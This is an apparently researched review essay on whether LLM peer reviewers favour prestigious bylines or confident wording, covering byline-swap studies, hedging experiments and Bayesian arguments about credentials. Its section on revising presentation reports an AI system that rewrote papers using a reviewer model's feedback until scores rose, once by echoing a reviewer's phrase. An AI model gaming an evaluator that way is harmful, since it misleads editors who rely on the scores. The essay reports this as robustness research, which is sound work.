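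For Pixtral-Large, the gap between bylines is 0.05 points. The gap between the groups of papers that human reviewers liked most and least is only about 0.2 points, with or without figures. If the byline gap is real, it is therefore about a quarter as large.

Zhao and colleagues found an effect several times larger, but its ratio to the effect of quality was similar. Five models from 2026 scored papers 0.32 points higher on average when the prompt described a famous author than when it described a little-published one. The models gave between 4.3 and 5.6 to papers that human reviewers had rated 2.7 on average, and between 5.7 and 6.5 to papers that the reviewers had rated 6.4. The difference is roughly one point, so the byline affected scores about a third as much as quality did. Both ratios are crude, partly because human ratings are a noisy measure of quality. But they suggest that an editor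 who ranked papers by score might have as much reason to worry about Pixtral's 0.05 points as about the larger effect in the newer models.

Compressed scores can still be informative if the small differences between them put papers in a sensible order. In Lu and colleagues' study of finance papers, GPT-4o's overall scores averaged 81.9 out of 100 with a standard deviation of only 2.4. Yet a paper scoring one standard deviation higher was 44% more likely to appear in one of the three leading finance journals within two years, an increase of 2.9 percentage points on a base rate of 6.5%. Stretching the scale does not guarantee a better order. *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* (2026) found that showing models historical reference scores and telling them to score lower brought their averages closer to human ones but made their ranking of papers agree less with the human ranking.

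Lu and colleagues also offer some evidence that GPT-4o judged more than the authors' credentials. The model could see authors' names, but its scores predicted publication even after the researchers controlled for the authors' schools, publication records and editorial positions. This held for scores on correctness and clarity, but not for originality or significance. However, the researchers did not vary the names, so the study cannot show whether they affected the scores. The evidence is also thin, because only 18 of the 276 papers appeared in those three journals.

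The scores of these finance papers are so narrowly spread that even a small prestige effect could matter. The 0.8-point penalty that Howell and colleagues found for a less prestigious university would be a third of a standard deviation here.

### Effects that change from one document to another

Popov tested some of the newest models in a preregistered experiment that changed only each text's filename. In October 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon rated the writing in four of Popov's own unpublished texts: an overview of junior chess in Wales, a teaching assignment, an exam answer on economics and part of a book. The filename named a person (Sergey or Chen), an AI system (ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini) or no author. Each model rated each combination of text and filename 152 times, on a scale from 0 to 10 with one decimal place.

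The average effects were mostly small, and their direction varied by model. Naming an AI system as the source, rather than Sergey or nobody, lowered scores by 0.09 points with GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.20 with Gemini 4 Argon, but raised them by 0.12 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. The effects on individual documents were much larger. The largest difference between two filenames on the same text was 0.85 points, in Claude Sonnet 5.5's scores for the book extract. Gemini scored documents labelled Chen only 0.05 points below those labelled Sergey on average, but this average included scores 0.24 points higher for Chen on the exam answer and 0.35 points lower on the book extract.

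Random variation between runs cannot explain these reversals, because Popov averaged so many ratings. The label seems to have interacted with something in the text. To find out how common this was, Popov ran a second study with 90 texts written by AI models and two more labels. The effect of a label on a particular document can be divided into two parts:

effect of label on document = average effect of that label + adjustment specific to that document

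A label's effect can be split into a part that is the same for every text and a part that varies between texts and averages out to zero. After correction for random noise, the shared part accounted for about 64% of the variance in label effects with GPT-6.1 Sol and 63% with Gemini 4 Argon, but only 18% with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Most of a label's influence on Claude therefore depended on which document it was attached to. An audit that reported only the average would miss most of that influence, because one author's half-point loss would be cancelled out by another's half-point gain.

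The label's effect could also depend on how the model received the text. In a small follow-up with the exam answer, labelling it as Claude's work raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's average score from 3.56 to 4.25 when Popov sent the text through an outside service. The label made almost no difference when another Claude model passed the text to Sonnet (5.57 without it and 5.58 with it), and it lowered the score from 4.77 to 4.49 when Sonnet opened an uploaded file. The follow-up covered only one model and one document, but it suggests that an audit run through a programming interface may not predict how a chatbot treats a manuscript that a referee uploads.

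Popov's experiment tested how names and AI labels affect judgments of writing quality, not how universities affect judgments of research quality, so it is not a direct test of prestige. The names "Sergey" and "Chen" carry no information about a person's achievements. The study is most useful as a warning about small samples of papers. If the effect of a prestigious affiliation also depends on the document, the average from the ten papers used by Howell and colleagues could be misleading.

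### Affiliations, countries and academic rank

Popov cites a 2026 study by Rospocher, *Author metadata affects large language model scores in scientific peer review*, which found that authors' publication metrics and their institutions' standing affected models' judgments. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Peer Review in Transplantation Research* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion after testing Llama 3.3, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and a distilled version of DeepSeek R1. The models read 200 recent transplantation papers and guessed which quarter of the journal rankings each had come from. They did this with no affiliation shown, with the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) as the affiliation, and with the Walter Reed Army Institute, which came last in the citation ranking the study used.

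None of the models showed a statistically significant association between affiliation and ranking. Qwen 2.5 (p = 0.054) and Gemma 2 (p = 0.08) came closest. The study's abstract describes these two as "substantially biased" in the same sentence that reports no affiliation bias in any of the models.

The published counts are less conclusive than either description suggests. Together, the five models placed 49.7% of papers in the top half of journals with no affiliation, 51.5% with Walter Reed and 53.6% with the NIH. Each model placed more papers in the top half with the NIH than with Walter Reed, by between 2 and 10 papers out of 200. If affiliation had no effect and the models' results were independent, all five would differ in the same direction about one time in sixteen. The researchers used a chi-square test, which treats the four journal groups as unordered categories and ignores that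 each model judged the same papers three times. A test that used this information would have been better at detecting a small, consistent shift.

The choice of Walter Reed may also have weakened the contrast, since it is a real military research institute that a model could well consider respectable. The models were poor judges of the papers. The best model placed 35% of them in the right quarter, compared with 25% for random guessing, and the models rarely used the lowest category. Alharbi's study likewise found a small prestige effect alongside little ability to tell papers apart.

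The transplantation study also describes an earlier test by von Wedel and colleagues, who combined 30 abstracts with 30 affiliations and asked GPT-3.5 to accept or reject them. Acceptance rates differed by 1.7 percentage points between higher- and lower-ranked affiliations, compared with 12.5 points in an earlier study of human reviewers. This comparison is one of the few direct arguments that LLM reviewers might be less biased than people. But the two figures come from different tasks and papers, and GPT-3.5 is now very old.

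Leyva-Vázquez and Smarandache (2026), in *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models*, tried to separate the effect of a university's prestige from that of its country. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B rated applicants for scholarships, jobs, loans and grants. The applicants came from one prestigious and one less prestigious university in each of two regions: MIT and Framingham State in the United States, and the National Autonomous University of Mexico and Ecuador's University of Guayaquil in Latin America. Prestige raised ratings by 0.185 points out of 10 (95% confidence interval 0.093 to 0.275), and the university being in the United States raised them by 0.126 (0.037 to 0.218).

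Nearly all the difference in those averages was between MIT and the other universities. Applicants from MIT scored 7.76, while those from UNAM, Framingham State and Guayaquil scored 7.53, 7.47 and 7.45. The direct comparison between UNAM and Framingham State was not significant. The study may therefore have measured a bonus for one exceptionally famous university more than a general preference for prestige. Another of its experiments, which used four universities in four countries, also put MIT ahead and found little difference between the universities of Chile and Colombia. An audit that compared two ordinary universities might find no effect, even in a model that favours MIT.

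The same researchers found a much larger effect for journals. An applicant who had published in *Nature* scored 1.94 points higher than one who had published in *Neutrosophic Computing and Machine Learning*, a small journal that Leyva-Vázquez edits. But the models were rating applicants, and where someone has published is relevant evidence about them. The result does not show that the models would rate a manuscript higher because its author had once published in *Nature*.

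Higher academic rank does not always help. In *Need or Reputation?*, AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026) told five models to play a professor who could share a paper, a dataset or a CV with only one person: an undergraduate, a PhD candidate, a postdoctoral researcher or a tenured professor. Most models favoured the PhD candidate, and GPT-4o did so in 1,567 of 1,568 decisions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred the tenured professor when the request was for a CV. Because the models were deciding who should get access, a student's greater need may have outweighed a professor's reputation.

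In a pilot for the same study, the models received one request at a time and approved all of them, whatever country the person came from. Preferences between countries appeared only when the models had to choose between people. An LLM reviewer that gives every paper a 7 might likewise show a preference if an editor asked it which of two papers to accept. But some models' choices depended heavily on the order of the options. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, picked the first of two people from different countries 75% of the time.

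### Why the tests disagree

The age of the models does not explain much. Alharbi's two models date from late 2024 and early 2025. Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested nine models from about the same time, and all nine favoured stronger universities. Newer models also differ from one another, and a result for one model may not apply even to a closely related one. In the 2026 experiment by Zhao and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol did not give famous authors higher ratings, but GPT-5.5 and three Claude models did, by 0.2 to 0.6 points.

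Alharbi's use of invented institutions is a more plausible explanation, but only a partial one. A model may have learned negative associations with a real university from its training data, but it would have far fewer associations with an invented name. This could hide a penalty for low-prestige institutions, but it doesn't explain why elite institutions, which were presumably familiar, raised scores by only 0.01 and 0.02 points compared with anonymous papers.

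The strength of the cue probably matters more. Instead of naming a university, Zhao and colleagues' prompt described the most prestigious author as "a senior researcher well known in the field, with over 100,000 citations". A model would have to infer that importance from an ordinary affiliation, so it would be a mistake to expect the same effect from one. The reviewers could also give only even-numbered scores, so Claude Opus 5's half-point increase is equivalent to raising about one paper in four by two points.

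Letting the model read more of the paper, which gives it more evidence about quality, reduced the effect of credentials slightly at most in tests by Zhao and colleagues. The gap between the famous and the little-published author was 0.39 points with the abstract alone, 0.32 with the introduction added, and 0.32 with the full main text. However, their separate comparison of prompts gives a gap of 0.18 for what should be the same setup as one of the 0.32 results, and they do not explain the difference. Whichever figure is right, the length of the text seems unlikely to account for Alharbi's null result.

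Score compression and rounding could explain more of it. Alharbi averaged three reviews of each version, but used a low-randomness setting, which keeps a model close to its most likely answer. A slight preference like the one Macharla Vasu and colleagues found in soft ratings might therefore barely show in the scores.

Compression also changes how often a preference would affect a decision. If a conference accepted every paper that Alharbi's models scored at least 6, almost all papers would be accepted and the byline would hardly matter. If it instead accepted the top third by score, the cutoff would fall among many nearly tied papers, and a few hundredths of a point could decide whether a paper was accepted. Macharla Vasu and colleagues set their thresholds according to a realistic acceptance rate, which is one reason they found changed decisions despite small differences in scores.

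In human peer review, a prestige effect can be absent from the scores and appear later. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026) found that, among papers with borderline scores in 2021, 55.7% of those with an author at a top-25 institution were accepted, compared with 45.2% of the rest. In 2025 the figures were 48.3% and 44.9%. Reviewers scored the two groups almost the same, and most of the gap arose in the final decision. The gap was also larger for papers whose authors could be identified from a preprint. Most tests of LLM reviewers measure only the score, so they would miss this kind of bias.

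Multiple testing can also make studies disagree, because a study that makes many comparisons will usually produce some significant results by chance. In the transplantation study, three of the 60 combinations of model, affiliation and journal group passed the usual 5% threshold. That is about as many as expected by chance, and none of the three fitted a preference for prestigious affiliations. But chance does not easily explain why all nine models in the study by Macharla Vasu and colleagues leaned towards the stronger universities.

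Much of the disagreement is therefore about the size of the effect and whether a given study could detect it. Alharbi's results and the transplantation counts both lean slightly towards prestige and are consistent with the small university effects found in other models. The evidence fits a modest preference for prestige that varies with the model, the paper and the cue, and grows when the model is told that the author is famous. It does not support the claim that LLM reviewers in general are free of this preference.

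The evidence is less direct for the models of late 2026, because no published study appears to have tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon by swapping the universities on research papers. Apart from Popov's, the closest test is *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), which changed only each paper's statement about how the authors had used AI. Sonnet and Argon gave significantly worse judgments when the statement attributed the work to an AI agent, while smaller models from the same companies did not. The study included no OpenAI models. It also ran the models at low reasoning effort, so it is unclear whether more reasoning would make a reviewer disregard the statement or give it more weight.

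## The case that confident presentation matters more than credentials

If wording and layout affect an LLM reviewer's scores more than authors' names do, double-blind review leaves the larger problem in place, because it hides the names but not the writing. However, the evidence is much better for some aspects of presentation than for others.

### Confident and hedged wording

The best experiment on tone is *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers as *Justice in Judgment*, an earlier test of the effect of affiliations. They had Claude Opus 5 write a confident version and a cautious version of 504 submissions to ICLR 2026, half of them accepted and half rejected. The versions differed mainly in their hedges, such as "may" and "suggests", which soften a claim, and their boosters, such as "clearly" and "demonstrates", which strengthen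 it. The cautious versions had 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words and the confident ones 0.8. The researchers told Claude to keep every claim, number and citation, and to leave the length and structure about the same. Six models then reviewed each version separately, without the authors' names, and scored it from 1 to 10. The last column gives the share of papers that a model would have accepted in only one of the two versions.

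| Model | Original | Confident | Cautious | Accepted only if confident / only if cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.55 | 3.62 | 3.48 | 5.6% / 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.68 | 4.58 | 4.17 | 21.0% / 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5.29 | 4.74 | 4.52 | 15.1% / 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 7.12 | 7.24 | 6.73 | 0.2% / 0.0% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 8.02 | 8.02 | 7.71 | 0.2% / 0.0% |
| GLM 4.7 | 6.28 | 6.12 | 5.34 | 19.6% / 7.9% |

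All six models scored the confident versions higher than the cautious ones, by 0.14 to 0.78 points. They also gave the confident versions higher marks for soundness, significance and evidence, so tone affected their ratings of the substance of the research. Another pair of rewrites, which imitated native and non-native academic English, made almost no difference to the overall scores.

As with affiliations, the effect on decisions depends on the acceptance threshold. Macharla Vasu and colleagues set it at 4.5, close to Claude Sonnet 4.6's average score. Gemma's scores moved slightly more than Sonnet's, but nearly all were far above 4.5, so almost none of its decisions changed.

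The scores for the original papers suggest that the models mostly penalized caution. The originals had 1.5 hedges per 1,000 words. The cautious versions had about nine times as many, while the confident versions were fairly close to the originals. Every model scored the cautious versions below the originals. Only GPT-5.5 and Gemma scored the confident versions significantly above the originals, by 0.07 and 0.12 points, and Sonnet and Gemini scored the originals higher. These comparisons are less well controlled than those between the two rewrites, because Claude was also instructed to delete references to appendices when rewriting.

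A follow-up with GPT-5.5, Sonnet and Gemini supports the same reading. Adding hedges to the confident versions lowered scores in all three models. Adding boosters to the cautious versions lowered scores even further. Simple automatic rules inserted these words, so some of the drop may come from awkward sentences. Even so, the results fit a penalty for heavy hedging better than they fit the paper's conclusion that LLM reviewers reward confident rhetoric.

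The review instructions warned against giving "unwarranted benefit of the doubt to vague or unconvincing sections". Sonnet's preference was just as strong when the researchers left that warning out, which suggests that the warning didn't cause the penalty.

An older study, *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), found a similar penalty. It introduced EMBER, a set of tests in which a model decides whether a short answer to a factual question is correct, given a reference answer. GPT-4o recognised 92.7% of correct answers in plain wording, 91.2% with a phrase expressing confidence, and 73.7% with one expressing doubt, such as "I'm not sure". Llama 3 8B fell from 95.0% to 47.8% when correct answers expressed doubt, while GPT-4 Turbo rose slightly. Human judges, who saw a sample of 100 questions covering right and wrong answers, were correct 87.3% of the time with plain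 answers and 87.0% with doubtful ones.

GPT-4o's drop is plainly a mistake, because a judge that has the reference answer doesn't need to consider how sure the writer sounded. But checking a one-line answer is much easier than reviewing a paper, and all the models in EMBER date from 2024 or earlier.

### When a response to tone is a mistake

In a research paper, a hedge can tell the reader something. Suppose a team tests a new training method on one image dataset, and accuracy rises by 3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 to 5. The team could describe the result in three ways:

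- Hedged: "Our results might suggest that the method could improve accuracy on this dataset, where we saw an apparent gain of about 3 points."
- Calibrated: "The method improved accuracy on this dataset by 3 points (95% interval 1 to 5). We did not test it on other datasets."
- Overconfident: "The method reliably improves image classification, with a gain of 3 points."

If the rest of the paper is the same, a good reviewer should rate the experiment the same in all three cases. The hedged version might lose a little for clarity, because it makes the result sound more doubtful than it is. The overconfident version should lose more, because one dataset cannot support a claim about image classification in general. A reviewer is wrong to prefer the overconfident version to the calibrated one, or to judge the experiment weaker because of the hedging.

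There is one complication. Authors often know about problems that they have not written down, and heavy hedging may be a sign of them. Suppose that authors hedge heavily about 40% of shaky results and 20% of sound ones. By Bayes' rule,

odds that a hedged result is sound = odds beforehand × (0.20 ÷ 0.40)

A reader who began with odds of 2 to 1 that the result was sound should now put the odds at even. In the rewriting experiment this inference would have been wrong, because Claude had added hedges to every paper, but the reviewing models had no way to detect this. The more of the evidence a reviewer can check, the less it should rely on the authors' tone. The models in this experiment could check the tables and equations but not the figures, which the researchers had left out.

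So the lower marks for soundness and evidence are probably an error, though a more forgivable one than GPT-4o's in EMBER. The experiment is weaker evidence on whether overconfidence raises marks, because Claude had instructions not to make any claim stronger or broader than the original, and nobody checked whether the originals were calibrated.

### Admitted limitations

Unlike hedging, stating a limitation gives the reviewer a specific fact about the work. Authors may still worry that reviewers will use it against them. *Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations* (2026) cites a finding that 27% of biomedical papers discuss no limitations, and notes that some authors mention minor weaknesses but avoid deeper ones because they fear rejection.

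In 2024, Ye and colleagues found that LLM reviewers tend to repeat the limitations that authors admit. Across 500 papers with stated limitations, GPT-4o's reviews overlapped with the authors' own lists 4.5 times as much as human reviews did. An author might exploit this by admitting a problem that is easy to fix, so that the review dwells on it. But the researchers did not test whether admitting a limitation changed the score, and repeating a real limitation is not necessarily bad reviewing.

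Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, tested whether deleting the stated limitations from 21 papers changed the scores that much newer models gave them. To control for length, Guo compared the result with deleting the same amount of background text. Removing the limitations did not raise scores from GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. Newer Claude models often listed honest limitations among a paper's strengths.

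This is the best evidence on whether candour lowers a paper's score, and it suggests that candour doesn't. However, the sample is small, and the scores may be too close together to show an effect. Each of the two GPT models gave 23 of the 24 papers in Guo's main sample a score of 2 on a scale from 1 to 4.

Two related results are easy to confuse with this one. *LLM-REVal* (2025) found that three LLM reviewers gave lower scores to papers about fairness risks, adversarial attacks and the limitations of models than to matched papers on other subjects. That result concerns the papers' topics, not their openness about their own weaknesses. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* studied openness about the use of AI. Statements that AI had helped with writing, code or research feedback made no significant difference to any of the six reviewers, compared with a statement that the authors had used no AI.

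### Length and appendices

Ye and colleagues also grouped 1,000 papers by length and found that GPT-4o's reviews of longer papers more often translated into positive ratings. Longer papers may simply contain more experiments, so this does not show that length itself helped. In another test, they gave the model shorter and longer versions of the same papers. The average rating was 4.35 out of 10 when the model saw only the title, 5.11 with the abstract and introduction added, and 5.34 with the whole paper. Adding everything after the introduction therefore raised the average by less than a quarter of a point. A strong preference for length would probably have produced a larger increase, but the small increase also suggests that the model took little account of the methods and results.

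Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?*, found a similar correlation in the abstracts of 99,277 articles from the UK's 2021 national research assessment. In many fields, an abstract's length and linguistic complexity correlated more strongly with ChatGPT's scores than with the experts'. But the expert scores were for whole departments, so they are imprecise measures of individual articles. That alone would weaken their correlation with features of the abstract, even if the experts' scores for individual articles were as closely related to length and complexity as ChatGPT's were.

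With current models, extra text seems to make little difference to the rating. Guo normally gave the models only the main text, up to a limit of 60,000 bytes. When three models received the full text without a limit, 67 of 68 ratings stayed the same. A four-point scale would miss small changes, but this test is more direct than comparing long papers with short ones.

Added material can also give a reviewer more to criticise. In *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix*, Ghosh, Saim and Jiang (2026) had two OpenAI models (GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra) and two Claude models (Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5) review papers with appendices of at least 15 pages. For submissions to ICLR 2027, 62% of the weaknesses the models listed drew at least partly on the appendix. In human reviews from ICLR 2021 to 2024, the figure was 8.4%, although those were different papers, some with shorter appendices. For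 reviews by GPT-5, an older model, the figure was below 30%.

Only 14% of the models' criticisms relied on the appendix alone. In many of the others, the models compared a claim in the main text with a detail in the appendix, which shows close attention to content, even if the detail is minor. Ghosh and colleagues did not examine scores or check whether the criticisms were right, so their results do not show whether a long appendix helps or hurts a paper.

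### Numbers and technical detail

In a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, *Surface or Substance?*, Al-Amodi (2026) tested whether GPT-4o mini gives higher scores to abstracts that contain numbers. Al-Amodi removed the numbers by hand from 36 abstracts submitted to ICLR 2024, and the average score fell by 1.97 points on a scale from 1 to 100 (p = 0.002). Adding numbers to another 27 abstracts raised the average by 1.64 points (p = 0.034). The AI search tool Perplexity wrote these additions from the full papers, and Al-Amodi checked them for accuracy. As Al-Amodi acknowledges, Perplexity's prose may also have raised the scores, so the removal test is more reliable.

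The larger difficulty is that numbers are often evidence. One edit replaced a balanced accuracy of 86.6% with "high balanced accuracy" and deleted the 30.5% figure for an average improvement. A reviewer who sees only the edited abstract has less information about the results, which is a good reason to give a lower score. To isolate the effect of technical-looking detail, an experiment would have to add numbers that have no bearing on the paper's claims.

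### Revising the whole presentation

The largest effect comes from a NeurIPS 2026 workshop paper, *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (Yang, Sha and colleagues, 2026). An AI system revised recent preprints without changing the experiments, figures, equations or numerical results. It could rewrite parts such as the abstract, introduction and discussion, and it used feedback from the LLM reviewer over several rounds. Scores rose by 1.47 points out of 10 with Claude Sonnet 4, 1.24 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.91 with GPT-5 mini.

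These gains are larger than the prestige effects in the byline swaps, but they come from persistent optimisation and do not show how much ordinary differences in writing matter. Part of them may also be luck, because the system kept whichever version the reviewer scored highest. In the same study, a single rewrite raised scores by only 0.33 points with Sonnet 4 and 0.25 with Sonnet 4.5. A single rewrite is fairer to compare with a byline swap, which is also one change, and its effect is about the same size as the 0.32 points that Zhao and colleagues found for a famous author.

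Changing how a paper framed its contribution worked better than polishing its sentences. Some of the reframing arguably went beyond presentation, since a better account of how a result relates to earlier work is part of a paper's reasoning, and a reviewer may be right to reward it.

One of the examples is harder to defend. The reviewer had criticised a paper for using only two datasets and given it 3 out of 10. When the revision called the same two datasets "complementary data regimes", the reviewer repeated the phrase as a strength and raised the score to 6. The evidence still had some effect, however, as scores for papers with real experimental gaps levelled off at around 5.0 to 5.5.

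### Comparing tone with credentials

The papers in *Style over Substance?* were anonymous, so hiding authors' names does not remove the effect of tone. It is unclear whether tone is a larger problem than credentials, because no published study appears to have varied both on the same papers. Ye and colleagues examined author names, limitations and length, but in separate experiments that do not allow a direct comparison.

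Confident wording appears to affect scores more than university affiliation does, but the evidence comes from two studies that are hard to compare. In *Justice in Judgment*, the effect of a university ranged from roughly 0.03 points on a ten-point scale for the least affected model to 0.18 for the most affected. In *Style over Substance?*, the effect of confident wording was 0.14 to 0.78 points. The studies used different models, and comparing them sets an ordinary affiliation against an extreme amount of hedging.

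The gap disappears when the credential cue is stronger. Both the tone experiment and the one by Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5.5. Confident wording raised its scores by 0.14 points, while describing the author as famous rather than little-published raised them by at least 0.2. The results for GPT-4o mini are similar. Removing the numbers from an abstract lowered its scores by about 2% of the scale, compared with effects of about 6% for a famous economist's name and between 0.4 and 4% for a university. The papers and instructions differed in each case, so these figures cannot establish that credentials matter more, but they also do not support the claim that confident presentation does.

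The importance of tone also depends on how much it varies among real papers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took off 0.41 points for an extra 12.8 hedges per 1,000 words. If the penalty is proportional and the accompanying change in boosters had no effect, two submissions that differ by three hedges per 1,000 words would score only about 0.1 points apart, which is within the range of the university effects. The claim that tone matters more than credentials will remain unproved until a study varies both the bylines and the wording of the same papers by about as much as they vary among real submissions.

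## The case that credentials are legitimate evidence

An author's credentials may deserve some weight, and a prestige effect is a mistake only if the reviewer gives them too much. Reviewers rarely see the raw data or rerun an experiment, so they take part of most papers on trust. If a model scores a paper slightly higher under a Stanford byline, the difference could be a reasonable adjustment for the parts it cannot check.

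### Why a reader might rely on track records

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. Goldman considers five kinds of evidence: the arguments on each side, how many other experts agree with each side, how other experts rate the two (including the degrees and posts the two hold), signs of bias, and track records.

Laypeople have difficulty using arguments to decide which expert to trust, because only an expert can check many of the premises. They may notice that one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't, and infer that the first knows more. But Goldman warns that a polished speaker can give this impression without knowing more. LLM reviewers that give higher scores to confident prose may be making a similar mistake.

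Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise, because anyone may be able to check later what only experts can assess today. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day will know. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must have some expertise. If people with proven expertise train or vouch for others, it is reasonable to expect that those people have some expertise too. This is probably the best argument for giving weight to a university's name, although Goldman notes that some experts train and certify people more carefully than others.

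Information about who produced a study can also count against it. Goldman cites an analysis of research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of studies sponsored by drug companies. Reviewers need to know who funded a study to allow for this difference.

Some philosophers call for more deference to experts than Goldman does. *Preemptive Authority* describes the view that an expert's judgment replaces a layperson's own reasons instead of being weighed alongside them. *The Weaknesses of Weak Preemptionism* objects that some moderate versions of this view cannot explain how a layperson could rationally keep disagreeing with an authority. The strong view would defeat the purpose of peer review, since a reviewer who found an error in a famous author's proof would have to ignore it. Defending the use of credentials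 requires only the weaker claim that they are one piece of evidence among others.

### When an argument screens off its author

If a well-known accountant says that a column of figures adds up to 4,310, the accountant's reputation is a reason to believe it. For someone who has added up the column and checked the result, the reputation hardly matters. In the language of probability, the calculation screens off the reputation. For a research paper, screening off means that

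P(sound | argument, credentials) = P(sound | argument)

This holds only if the reader has the whole argument and can judge every step. A short proof may meet that condition, but an experimental paper usually does not, because it leaves out many small checks and decisions, and perhaps contrary evidence that a better-informed author would have known about.

An invented example shows what happens in between. Suppose that 30% of the papers from group A are sound, and 20% of those from group B. A reviewer reads a paper and forms a favourable view, which is four times as likely if the paper is sound as if it is not. By Bayes' rule,

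odds after reading = odds before reading × 4

For group A, the odds that the paper is sound are (30 ÷ 70) × 4, or about 1.7 to 1, which is a 63% chance. For group B, they are (20 ÷ 80) × 4, or 1 to 1, which is a 50% chance. The last row of the table shows the same calculation for a much better reader, who is 99 times as likely to view a sound paper favourably as an unsound one.

| Evidence | Group A | Group B | Gap |
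|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials only | 30% | 20% | 10 points |
| Plus a fairly informative reading (4 times) | 63% | 50% | 13 points |
| Plus a very informative reading (99 times) | 97.7% | 96.1% | 1.6 points |

Credentials should therefore count for very little when the reading is good enough, but a mediocre reading does not have that effect and here slightly widens the gap.

LLM reviewers have sometimes been much worse than mediocre. The two models Alharbi tested missed about seven in eight planted flaws with an ordinary prompt. At that rate, a sound paper would be at most 1.14 times as likely as a paper with one such flaw to get a review that found no flaws. Such a review would raise the figures in the example only to about 33% and 22%. The case for relying on credentials is therefore strongest for the models that are worst at checking papers, and it weakens as models improve.

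### Editors who know the author

In *When journal editors play favorites*, Heesen (2017) applies similar reasoning to journal editors. In the model, authors differ in the average quality of their work, each author's papers vary around that average, and reviews measure a paper's quality with some error. The editor's only aim is to publish good papers, and the editor knows the average quality of some authors' work but not of others'.

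*On Equitable Non-Anonymous Review*, a reply to Heesen, gives a version with simple numbers. The average author is at 0, all three kinds of variation have a variance of 1, and the editor accepts papers with an expected quality above 2. The editor's best estimate of a paper's quality is

- ⅔ × the review score, for an unknown author;
- ½ × the review score + ½ × the author's average, for a known author.

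To be accepted, a paper by an unknown author needs a review score above 3. The threshold is 2 for a known author whose papers average 2, and 4 for one whose papers average 0. Known and unknown authors are equally good as groups, yet the editor accepts 5.1% of papers from known authors and 4.2% from unknown ones. The accepted papers from known authors are also better on average, because the editor has more information about those authors. Both differences disappear if reviews are perfectly accurate.

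Heesen argues that this benefit exists mainly in laboratory sciences, where readers have to trust that the authors did the experiment as described. In mathematics, a careful reader can reproduce the argument from the page. As evidence that the benefit is real, Heesen cites studies of economics and accounting journals in which papers by authors with links to the editor received more citations. That evidence is weak, since well-connected authors may attract citations whatever the quality of their papers.

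Heesen nevertheless recommends hiding names from editors, because rejecting a good paper by an unknown author is unfair if the same paper by a known author would have been accepted. *On Equitable Non-Anonymous Review* proposes keeping the names and spending more reviewing effort on unfamiliar authors. If the original review score was the average of two reports, using only one report for known authors would lower their acceptance rate to 4.2% as well. Extra reports are easy to get from LLM reviewers, but several reports from one model may share the same errors.

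### Do identical texts make credentials irrelevant?

Howell and colleagues accept that an affiliation can indicate an author's resources and past work. But in their experiment, GPT-4o mini judged identical manuscripts attributed to different universities. They argue that prestige therefore gave no further information about the work, and that any effect it had on the scores was bias.

This is true from the researchers' point of view, because they had assigned the universities at random, but the model had no way to tell that they had. Identical texts make credentials irrelevant only if the text contains everything that bears on the judgment. Among ordinary submissions, two papers could have the same text and still differ in soundness. For example, two laboratories could submit the same report of an experiment on 400 mice, word for word, when one of them ran the experiment and the other made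 up the data. To distinguish them, a reader would have to use outside evidence, such as whether other teams had replicated each laboratory's earlier results.

Howell and colleagues also consider the defence that an editor might reasonably reject a weaker-looking paper because they expect a stronger one from a prestigious laboratory. They reply that their model judged each paper separately, with no queue and no limit on acceptances. This answers that defence but not Heesen's, in which the editor also has no queue and accepts any paper above a fixed standard, yet still benefits from knowing the author.

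The defence does not cover questions that the text can settle. A university's name cannot make a paragraph clearer, so it should not affect a rating for clarity, even if the university's laboratories are reliable. The same applies to a review quoted by Macharla Vasu and colleagues, in which Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite wrote that authors in Lagos might lack resources. That would be a sensible concern about a research proposal, but a finished paper reports what the authors managed to do, so their resources matter only if the reviewer suspects that they did not do it.

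If GPT-4o mini had used prestige in line with Heesen's argument, it should have penalized less prestigious universities most in laboratory science. The penalty was smallest in the physical sciences (0.5%), which fits, since in this study that group consisted of applied mathematics, computer science, engineering and statistics. But the penalty was larger in the social sciences (1.7%) than in biology (1.1%), which does not fit well. Each group had only three or four papers, so the pattern is weak evidence either way.

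A byline swap measures how much weight a model gives to credentials. It does not show how much weight they deserve.

### Mistaken assumptions

The defence also works only if the model's assumptions about authors are roughly right. Suppose that only 20% of papers in each group of the invented example were sound. After the fairly informative reading, a reviewer who had assumed 30% for group A would overestimate its papers' chance of being sound by 13 percentage points. Models' assumptions may well be wrong, since the CVs that models generated for Howell and colleagues reversed the real relationship between a university's prestige and tenure.

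Psychology offers some evidence about which credentials deserve weight. *A discipline-wide investigation of the replicability of Psychology papers* (Wu, Yang and Uzzi, 2023) found that papers were more likely to replicate if their authors had more publications and citations, but that university prestige was unrelated to replication. The sample included more than 14,000 papers from six leading journals, according to Notre Dame News' *Machine learning model has the potential to scale up replication research*.

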